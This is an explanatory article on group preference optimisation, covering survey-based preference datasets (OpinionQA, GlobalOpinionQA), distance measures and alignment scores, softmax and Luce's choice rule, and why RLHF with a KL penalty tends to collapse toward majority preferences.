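# Group preference optimisation: aligning language models to a population's preference distribution rather than a single consensus

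## Preference data for groups and the distribution to be predicted

Group preference optimisation is the problem of predicting how the members of a group divide over the possible answers to a new question, given a few examples of what the group prefers. In one survey, Pew Research Center asked people in 21 countries and territories whether military force against countries that may seriously threaten their own, but have not attacked it, can often, sometimes, rarely or never be justified. Among those who answered, 69% of Americans and 29% of Spaniards chose "often" or "sometimes", while 53% of Spaniards chose "never".

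*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on another question, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians said a strong economy is more important than a good democracy. Suppose a predictor receives Russians' answers on military force and a dozen other matters, and has to predict how they divide on this question. Its estimate must be close to 83%, because "most Russians choose the economy" would also be true if the share were 55%.

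Researchers took up the problem because of language models, which are programs that assign a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text and write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A language model can also compute an embedding of any text, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. To make a model's responses more acceptable to people, developers commonly use human judgements to train a reward model, which scores the quality of each response with a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang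 and Grover, 2023) presents GPO, the best-known method for the task, which learns these differences.

### From a survey table to preference tuples

Zhao and colleagues define a group as any collection of agents, such as a country, a religion, an income bracket or even one person. A group's preference distribution on a question gives the share of the group that chooses each possible answer, or response option, and the shares sum to 1. If the group is one person who picks one answer, that answer has a share of 1 and the others 0.

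For the question on military force, the public data file *llm global opinions* contains these shares, here rounded to three places:

| Response option | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Often justified | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| Sometimes justified | 0.458 | 0.196 |
| Rarely justified | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| Never justified | 0.135 | 0.526 |

The unrounded American figures are 22, 44, 17 and 13, each divided by 96. Presumably 4% of the sample gave no answer and somebody rescaled the rest to total 100%. Even this small decision affects what "the American distribution" is.

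Each entry in the table becomes one preference tuple for the predictor. The tuple contains the text of the question joined to the text of an answer option, and the country's share for that option. For the United States, the question with "often justified" is paired with 0.229, and the question with "sometimes justified" with 0.458. The four options give four tuples for each country. The texts are the same in both sets, so only the numbers distinguish Spain from the United States.

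In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th question-and-option pair and $y_i^g$ is the preference of group $g$ for it. For a question $q$ with $T$ options the preference distribution is

$$P_g(q) = (y_1^g, \dots, y_T^g), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{T} y_i^g = 1.$$

Each group's tuples fall into a context set and a target set. The predictor receives the texts and numbers of the context set, but only the texts of the target set, and must predict the missing numbers. Zhao and colleagues keep all the options of a question in the same set. Otherwise, if the context set contained three of the shares for a four-option question, the predictor could find the fourth by subtraction. A predictor usually produces an unrestricted score for each option first, and the softmax function then converts the scores into shares.

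### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most work on the task draws on two collections of survey answers. One is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, race, driverless cars and trust in science. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. For every question, the dataset gives the distribution of answers for the whole US sample and for each of 60 demographic groups, defined by attributes such as region, age, education, religion, party and income. Each respondent $h$ has a weight $w_h$ that corrects for people whom the sample over- or under-represents. The weights sum to 1, and an option's share is the total weight of those who chose it.

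These groups overlap. The answers of a Protestant woman in the South who votes Republican count towards four of them, so if a researcher removes the "Republican" group from the training data, Republicans' answers remain in the data for other groups.

Durmus and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA to compare opinions between countries. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on people's beliefs. A country's share for an option is the number of respondents who chose it divided by the number who answered the question. According to Anthropic's description of the dataset, each row holds a question, its options, the source survey and a list of percentages for each country, but not the year. Some questions don't cover every country, such as one about Sweden's Moderate Party that has shares only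 for Sweden.

Studies seldom use all of either collection. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues selected 500 questions on which 22 of the groups frequently disagree, and Zhao and colleagues used the same questions and groups. Zhao and colleagues also chose 14 of the 138 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, to limit computation. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a still smaller selection.

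| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1,498 questions, 60 groups | 2,556 questions, 138 countries |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 questions, 22 groups | 2,554 questions, 14 countries |
| Meister and colleagues | 100 questions, 6 groups | 100 questions |

Choosing questions on which groups disagree makes it harder for a model to score well by giving every group the same answer, but the results may not carry over to questions on which the groups mostly agree.

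Some rows of GlobalOpinionQA also have faulty lists of options. In one, the question is whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but only two of the nine options answer it. The others belong to different questions, apparently because all the questions opened with the same words about which statement comes closer to the respondent's views. Greek and Polish respondents have their shares on the two options about terrorism. The American shares, 0.54 and 0.45, are on a pair about whether working with other countries can solve national problems, and the German shares are on pairs about the coronavirus and about compromise in foreign affairs. The American and German distributions in this row are therefore close to the maximum distance apart by any distance measure, regardless of what Americans and Germans think about terrorism. A row on relations with China has a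 milder fault, in that it lists two wordings of the same pair of answers as four options.

### Three distances and the alignment score

Judging a prediction requires a measure of how far it is from the observed distribution. The literature on this task uses three such measures. We can calculate each one from the American and Spanish shares above by treating the American column as a prediction of the Spanish one, made by someone who assumed that Spaniards think like Americans.

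Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|.$$

The differences here are 0.136, 0.262, 0.008 and 0.390, and half their sum is 0.399, so about 40% of the American respondents would have to change their answer for the two columns to match. Meister and colleagues average this quantity over groups and questions, and define the distributional alignment problem as making that average small.

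One-dimensional Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far each of those respondents would have to move. With the options numbered 1 to $N$, it is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a share $s$ by $k$ places counts as $s \times k$. Because the options lie on a line, this total equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. The American running totals are 0.2292, 0.6875 and 0.8646, and the Spanish ones are 0.0928, 0.2887 and 0.4742. The gaps are 0.1364, 0.3988 and 0.3904, which sum to 0.926. With four options the largest possible distance is 3, when everybody moves from one end to the other, so the normalised distance is 0.309.

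For the Jensen-Shannon distance one first forms the midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$, measures how far each distribution diverges from it, averages the two figures and takes the square root:

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

The two sums are 0.159 and 0.139, their average is 0.149, and the distance is 0.387. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Natural logarithms would give a distance of 0.322 for the same pair, so scores computed with different bases are not directly comparable.

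Neither total variation nor Jensen-Shannon distance depends on the order of the options. Shuffling "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never" in the same way in both columns would not change either result. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a prediction of "a fair amount" is close and a prediction of "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but total variation is 1 in both cases. The second and third rows below show the same problem for the question on force.

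| Distributions compared | Total variation | Wasserstein, normalised | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Spain | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.387 |
| All "often" and all "sometimes" | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| All "often" and all "never" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter on each option and Spain | 0.276 | 0.215 | 0.263 |

The choice of distance measure can also reverse a ranking on real answers. On this question, Italy is closer to the United States than Kuwait is by total variation (0.296 against 0.357), but Kuwait is closer by normalised Wasserstein distance (0.194 against 0.240). Fewer American answers would have to change to match the Italian shares than the Kuwaiti ones, but they would have to move further along the scale, because far fewer Italians than Americans answer "often" and far more answer "never".

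Using Wasserstein distance with the options numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 assumes that the step from "often" to "sometimes" is as large as the step from "rarely" to "never", but respondents were not asked whether it is. Options outside the scale also need a rule. Santurkar and colleagues exclude refusals and, when the last option is a hedge such as "neither", place it at the mean of the other positions.

The alignment score turns a distance into a measure on which higher is better. For a single question with $N$ options it is 1 minus the normalised distance,

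$$a(P,Q) = 1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The score for a whole set of questions is the mean of these values.

Zhao and colleagues use this form for OpinionQA. For GlobalOpinionQA they follow Durmus and colleagues and replace the fraction with the Jensen-Shannon distance, because they say the options there generally have no order and the dataset contains no ordinal values. The lack of ordinal values is a sound reason, but the claim about order is doubtful. The question on force has ordered options, as do others that run from "very big problem" to "not a problem at all" or from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable". For these questions, the score ignores whether misplaced probability falls on a nearby option or a distant one.

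The American column, used as a forecast for Spain, has an alignment score of 0.691 by Wasserstein distance and 0.613 by Jensen-Shannon. Because OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use different measures, a higher score on one than on the other doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction. A score well above zero can also be poor. Putting a quarter on each option, with no knowledge of Spain, would score 0.785 by Wasserstein distance, which is better than the American column's 0.691.

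### What kind of pluralism the task belongs to

"Pluralistic alignment" is the usual name for attempts to make a model reflect the variety of people's values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three such aims. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question; the term comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully reflects a particular perspective when told to. It is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

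*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism using an invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response sets out the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access unchanged. A steerable model, asked to put people with limited mobility first, argues consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model should produce them in those proportions. A model that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others. For example, it could list all three positions correctly but fail to predict that the last is the least popular.

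Predicting a group's shares combines two of the aims. Somebody names the group, and the predictor has to adapt to it, which is steering. What it must then reproduce is a set of frequencies, which is a distributional target. Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional aim in a form that covers the case,

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $g$ the reference group, and $M$ and $H$ stand for model and humans. Surveys of the field tend to file the method and its data separately. Sorensen and colleagues discuss GPO under steerable pluralism, as do Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, who put OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA under the evaluation of distributions. Both placements are right as far as they go, but a predictor that shifts towards a named group and gets the proportions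 wrong has failed at this task.

The formula includes $g$ because a model can match the overall preferences of a population while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, one of which prefers option A by 80% to 20% and the other option B by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts an even split overall, so its total variation is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

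*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also uses the initials GPO, for a family of training losses, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses them for "General Preference Optimization". *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the full name for an unrelated method of improving image generators. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the "group" is a batch of responses that a model samples for one prompt, not a group of people.

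## Theory: how softmax turns scores into a distribution

A predictor's score for an option can be any real number, such as 2, −0.3 or 40. Softmax turns the scores into shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If a question has $T$ options with scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the predicted share of option $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{s_j}}.$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, so the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Papers on language models often call the scores that go into softmax "logits".

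### Properties of the shares

Dividing one share by another cancels the total, which leaves

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = s_i - s_j.$$

The difference between two options' scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between their shares. An option that scores one point more than another gets a share about 2.72 times as large, and one that scores 0.69 points more gets a share about twice as large.

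The shares depend only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself. A score of 2 gives a share of 0.67 in the example above, but it would give a share below 0.001 if the only other score were 9.

Exponentials are always positive, so no finite score gives an option a share of exactly 0. Softmax therefore can't exactly match the observed shares of a one-person group, which are 1 and 0. For one of three options to get 99%, with the rest split equally, its score must be 5.3 points above the others. For 99.9% the gap must be 7.6 points, and no finite gap gives 100%.

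Dividing all the scores by a positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Every ratio between shares is raised to the power $1/\tau$. These are the results for the scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

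As the temperature approaches 0, the top option's probability approaches 1, and as the temperature rises, the three probabilities approach one third each. The order of the options stays the same throughout, so, as Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a model whose logits are in the wrong order can't reach the observed distribution at any temperature.

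### From shares back to scores

Softmax can be inverted by taking logarithms, which gives $\ln p_i = s_i - \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The last term is the same for every option, so setting each option's score to the logarithm of its share, plus any constant common to all options, reproduces the shares.

For example, an OpinionQA question that Jo prints asks what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education, to improve life for future generations. In the table, the constant sets the last option's score to 0.

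| Response option | Share | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | −0.620 | 2.624 |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | −1.079 | 2.165 |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | −2.501 | 0.743 |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | −3.244 | 0 |

Applying softmax to the scores returns the percentages, apart from a slight rescaling because the printed figures total 99.9%. This works for any positive shares, so softmax doesn't restrict the distribution for a single question, and any error in a prediction comes from the scores.

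The same arithmetic gives the adjustment that turns one group's shares into another's. If the scores are the logarithms of the American shares on military force from the previous section, adding −0.90 to the score for "often justified", −0.85 to "sometimes", 0.05 to "rarely" and 1.36 to "never" gives the Spanish shares after softmax. A predictor that adapts to Spain has to infer these four numbers, up to a common constant, from Spaniards' answers to other questions.

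### Fitting scores to observed shares

Training needs a loss, a number that is lower when the prediction is better. The usual choice for shares is cross-entropy. With observed shares $P_i$ and predicted shares $p_i$, it is

$$L = -\sum_i P_i \ln p_i = \ln\sum_j e^{s_j} - \sum_i P_i s_i,$$

where the second form comes from substituting the softmax formula and using the fact that the observed shares sum to 1. Differentiating with respect to the score of option $k$ gives $p_k$ from the first term and $-P_k$ from the second:

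$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - P_k.$$

The gradient for each option's score is its predicted share minus its observed share. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it raises the scores of options whose predicted share is too low and lowers the scores of those whose share is too high. It stops when every predicted share equals the observed one.

Suppose a model starts with equal scores on the education question and predicts 25% for each option. The derivatives are −0.289, −0.090, 0.168 and 0.211, so the first step raises the scores of "a top priority" and "important, but not a top priority". If the prediction for "a top priority" later rises above 54%, its derivative becomes positive and training lowers its score, even though it is the most popular answer. The loss at the observed distribution is 1.03. A model that put 97% on "a top priority"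 and 1% on each of the others would have a loss of 2.14, higher than the 1.39 for equal shares.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule, and Jo uses cross-entropy because it is one. Accuracy in picking the top option lacks this property, because it is the same whether the model gives that option 54% or 97%. Training on individual answers drawn in the observed proportions adds noise, but it has the same minimum as training on the shares because the gradient is the same on average. Zhao and colleagues trained some of the methods they compared with GPO this way.

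Economists had applied the same procedure to choice data for decades. McFadden's survey of models of choice between separate alternatives, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), gives the log likelihood as the number of people who chose each alternative times the logarithm of its predicted probability, summed over alternatives and situations. For a single question, dividing this by minus the number of respondents gives the cross-entropy above. Over many questions the two differ, because the log likelihood gives more weight to questions with more respondents, while a loss on shares weights a poll of 2,500 people the same as one of 10,000.

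McFadden also notes that the log likelihood is strictly concave when each score is a weighted sum of measured attributes, so it has only one maximum. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, but the scores are a nonlinear function of the network's weights, so training may stop at weights that fit poorly.

An older alternative, which McFadden traces to a 1944 paper by Berkson, inverts the observed frequencies and then fits the results by weighted least squares. For softmax, the inverted frequencies are log ratios of shares. The method takes little computation and did well in small samples in Berkson's simulations, but it fails when nobody chose one of the options, because the logarithm of 0 is not finite. Cross-entropy still works in that case, because the term for an observed share of 0 drops out of the sum.

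### Luce's rule and noisy utilities

So far softmax has been a convenient formula, but it also has an interpretation as a theory of how people choose. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). An obituary in Decision Science News states one of its consequences, the "ratio rule": each alternative has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. If the strength of option $i$ is $v_i$, then

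$$P_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

Any positive $v_i$ can be written as $e^{s_i}$ for some real $s_i$, and this substitution gives the softmax formula. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats the two names as equivalent.

Luce's rule describes choice probabilities without explaining where they come from. The economist Daniel McFadden, who set out his version of the model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), connected it to the idea that people choose whatever they value most. Suppose a respondent's utility for option $i$, meaning how much the respondent values it at that moment, is

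$$U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the same for everybody and $\varepsilon_i$ is random. The respondent picks the option with the highest utility. Let the random terms be independent draws from the distribution with $\Pr(\varepsilon < y) = \exp(-e^{-y})$, which McFadden calls Weibull and most later writers call Gumbel. Option $i$ wins with utility $u$ if its own utility is $u$ and every rival's is lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others, and integrating over $u$, gives

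$$\Pr(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_i - u} \exp\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)\,du = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The last step substitutes $t = e^{-u}$, which leaves the integral of a simple exponential. McFadden reports that the condition is also necessary, so noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option must have this form to yield Luce's rule. Other distributions also work when there are only two options, but with three this is the only one that does. Normally distributed noise, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927, leads to the probit model instead.

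The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, larger than the gap between neighbouring scores in the example of 2, 1 and 0, so the option with the lowest score still wins 9% of the time. Multiplying the noise by the temperature $\tau$ has the same effect on the shares as dividing the scores by $\tau$, so a low temperature describes people whose choices depend little on chance.

The noise could be indecision within each person or fixed differences between people, and we can't tell which from the shares alone. Thurstone's model has one person who draws a fresh set of utilities on each occasion. McFadden points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population in which each person has fixed utilities that differ from other people's. Shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 fit a group in which 67% always choose the first option, 24% always the second and 9% always the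 third, but they fit equally well a group in which everybody wavers and chooses the three options with those probabilities.

Asking the same people twice would separate the two cases. Everybody in the first group would repeat their answer, but only about 51% of the second group would if the two occasions were independent, because $0.67^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.51$. McFadden suggests that real populations may vary both within and between people, and calls for data to measure each part. A table with one set of shares per question doesn't contain that data, so correctly predicting that 24% of a group will choose an answer doesn't establish that the group contains a stable minority of that size. A single answer from one person also doesn't show how firmly they hold it.

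### When one option splits into two

Luce derived his rule from an assumption that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the relative odds of two options stay the same when others become available. Softmax has this property if the scores are fixed. The ratio $p_i/p_j = e^{s_i - s_j}$ depends only on the scores of the two options, so a new option takes the same proportion of every existing option's share.

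The assumption fails when the new option resembles one of the old ones. In an example McFadden calls a classical illustration, people split equally between a pony and a bicycle. Somebody then offers a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. People who wanted the pony still want it, so one would expect half to choose the pony and a quarter each bicycle. But because each pair ties, all three options must have the same score, so softmax predicts a third each. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960.

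The same thing can happen in a survey. Suppose the question on military force offered Americans both "sometimes justified" and "justified on some occasions", and the two options had the same score.

| Response option | Original list | Fixed scores, one option duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Often justified | 0.229 | 0.157 |
| Sometimes justified | 0.458 | 0.314 |
| Justified on some occasions | | 0.314 |
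| Rarely justified | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Never justified | 0.135 | 0.093 |

The two "sometimes" options now total 63%, up from 46%, and the share for "never" has fallen by almost a third, although nobody has changed their mind about force. Near-copies also occur in real data, as in the GlobalOpinionQA row that lists two wordings of the same answers about China as separate options.

Replacing the exponential with another function doesn't solve the problem. McFadden, drawing on a result by the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows that the problem affects every model in which the probabilities depend only on one average score per option. If the pony and the bicycle tie when offered alone, such a model gives them equal scores, so they must also tie when the second bicycle is added.

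One solution is to let the utilities of similar options be correlated. In a more general model that McFadden describes, people differ in how much they value attributes such as being alive or being mechanical, so somebody who prefers the pony to one bicycle almost certainly prefers it to the other. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the independence assumption "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a probit model that allows for correlation and differences in taste. According to McFadden, calculating the probabilities exactly took a lot of computation at the time with four or five alternatives and was impractical with more.

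A mixture of softmax distributions can also produce the split of a half, a quarter and a quarter. If half of a population gives the pony a very high score and the other half gives it a very low one, the population will divide this way even though each half follows Luce's rule exactly.

A predictor can also keep softmax and change the scores. In the survey example, subtracting $\ln 2$, or 0.69, from the scores of both "sometimes" options halves their strengths and restores all the other shares to their original values. To do this, the predictor must compute each option's score from the whole list of options, not just that option. Softmax then no longer guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding an option may change every score.

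Whether GPO can do this depends on its inputs. The part of GPO that predicts scores compares each target option with the context set but not with the other target options. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), who retrain this part in *PluralLLM*, write the prediction for an option as depending only on the context tuples and that option's own embedding. The embedding represents the question joined to one answer, but it might still contain information about the other options, because in an illustration in Zhao and colleagues the prompt lists all three possible answers below the question. A duplicate option could change all the scores if the embedded text includes that list, but not if it contains only the question and one answer. Zhao and colleagues tried versions that modelled dependence between the target preferences and found no noticeable improvement.

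The assumption is hard to test with ordinary survey tables because they usually record each question with only one list of options. A predictor could do well on these tables and still fail if the options changed.

### Applying softmax twice

Softmax is meant to be applied to scores, but a module that learns from preference tuples may learn to output the shares themselves. Applying softmax to those shares makes the distribution too flat. For example, suppose a module exactly predicts the observed shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 2.014, 1.221 and 1.105, so softmax returns 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25.

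Two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so after the extra softmax no option's share can exceed another's by more than a factor of $e$, or 2.72. The largest possible share for one of $T$ options is

$$\frac{e}{e + T - 1},$$

which is 0.73 with two options, 0.58 with three and 0.48 with four. If the module's outputs for four options sum to 1, no final share can be below 0.17 either. Spain's 53% for "never justified" and 9% for "often justified" are both out of reach, however good the module is.

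The alignment score may not reveal the mistake. If the module output the correct Spanish shares, softmax would turn them into 0.211, 0.234, 0.231 and 0.325. That prediction scores 0.842 by Wasserstein distance, above the 0.785 for equal shares, and could be mistaken for a mediocre prediction by a correctly built system. Accuracy in picking the top option would still be perfect, because softmax doesn't change the order.

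Lowering the temperature only partly fixes the problem. For the outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.31 would restore the ratio between the first and third shares, but the ratio between the second and third would require 0.14. Taking logarithms of the outputs before softmax fixes the problem fully, because the result is each output divided by the sum of the outputs. Alternatively, the programmer can apply softmax before computing the loss, as in the cross-entropy calculation above, so that the module is trained to output scores from the start.

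One method that Zhao and colleagues compare with GPO is a reward model trained separately for each group. They describe fitting its outputs to the preference values by squared error, which makes the outputs approximate shares, and then applying softmax so that the predictions for each question sum to 1. The extra softmax is a mistake because it would flatten the predictions even if the model had learned the shares perfectly. The model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on each group's answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted the small number of examples, but the extra softmax is another possible cause.

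The GPO paper applies softmax to the predictions for each question but doesn't specify whether this happens before or after the loss is computed. The loss includes the log probability of each preference value, $\log p_\theta(y_i)$, but the paper doesn't define the distribution $p_\theta$. If $p_\theta$ is a bell curve around the module's output, as in ordinary regression, the outputs will approximate shares and a later softmax will flatten them. A bell curve is plausible here because the architecture follows *Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022), which trained its model with a likelihood objective and tested it on regression problems. If softmax comes first and the loss is cross-entropy, this flattening doesn't occur.

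Later descriptions don't specify where softmax is applied. Srewa and colleagues call $y$ a "group preference probability" but only repeat the formula. The instructions for the released code, *Group Preference Optimization (GPO)* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), name the training script but do not describe its loss.

The published results give some indirect evidence against a double softmax. In one configuration, Zhao and colleagues report a mean alignment score of 0.946 for GPO on OpinionQA. After an extra softmax, even perfect outputs would score only 0.78 on the education question, 0.84 on the Spanish answers about military force and 0.92 on the American ones. The mean could still be 0.946 if most questions divided people fairly evenly, since a 60–40 split between two options would score 0.95. The question therefore remains open, but a predicted share above 0.48 on a four-option question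 would rule out an extra softmax on outputs between 0 and 1.

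## Theory: why a distribution and a single aggregate preference are different targets

The previous section used softmax to turn scores into shares. RLHF instead trains the policy (the language model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt) to maximise scores, or rewards. The resulting policy's probabilities usually differ from the group's shares, even if the rewards describe those shares perfectly.

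### Maximising reward

Suppose 60% of a group prefer the first of three responses, 30% the second and 10% the third. Let each response's reward be the logarithm of its share, which gives −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so that softmax would return the shares exactly. If the policy produces response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the reward is $r_i$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i.$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest reward. A policy that matched the shares would earn −0.90 on average, while one that always gave the first response would earn −0.51. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the best policy always gives the majority's response even if people split 51% to 49%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the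 optimum is also unstable. If support for one of two responses rises from just under half to just over half, the best policy switches from never giving that response to always giving it.

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same language model before RLHF. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. With reference probabilities $\rho_i$ and a positive constant $\beta$, the objective becomes

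$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, which is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. To find the optimum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero:

$$r_i - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i} - \beta + \lambda = 0.$$

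Solving for $\pi_i$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j \rho_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

If the reference is uniform, the $\rho$ terms cancel and $\beta$ acts as the softmax temperature. These are the results for the three responses above:

| $\beta$ | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.337 | 0.302 |
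| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Only $\beta = 1$ returns the shares. At 0.1 the first response gets 99.9%, although 40% of the group prefer something else.

However, a language model's reference distribution is never uniform, and it makes some texts far more likely than others. If the reference probabilities for the three responses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then $\beta = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29, so the second response becomes the most common. A developer who knew the target shares $P_i$ could cancel the effect of the reference by setting the reward to $\beta \ln(P_i/\rho_i)$. Standard RLHF doesn't make this correction because it fits the reward to human judgements alone.

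### Preference collapse and preference matching

With two responses and $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds are the reference odds multiplied by the odds that the rewards imply. Suppose 30% of people prefer the first response but the reference model gives it a probability of 99%. The policy's odds are then 99 × 3/7, or about 42 to 1, so it produces the less popular response 98% of the time. If the reference model gives one response zero probability, the policy never produces it, regardless of what people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse".

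They looked for it in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that differences in length may explain the extreme values, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments. If those average one half, ten extra fragments make a response about a thousand times less likely.

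Better reward data wouldn't remove the bias, which occurs even when the rewards represent people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early only reduces it, and penalties based on other f-divergences, the family of measures that includes KL, have the same fault. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, also favours majorities. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *No Preference Left Behind* that DPO's reward margins for minority preferences stayed negative and worsened during training.

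Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make the optimum equal to the softmax of the rewards. They replace the KL term with an unknown function $R$ of the response's own probability, and maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big).$$

The condition for an optimum is $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0$. If the policy matches the softmax of the rewards, then $r_i = \ln \pi_i + c$, where $c$ is the same for every response. Substituting this gives

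$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\ln \pi + c'.$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't affect the optimum. The $C_1$ terms add up to $C_1$ because the probabilities sum to 1, and the $C_2$ terms add the same amount for every response. The remaining term is $-\ln \pi$, and its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its responses. The coefficient of the entropy term must be 1, because any other value would change the temperature. The proof assumes that the language model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

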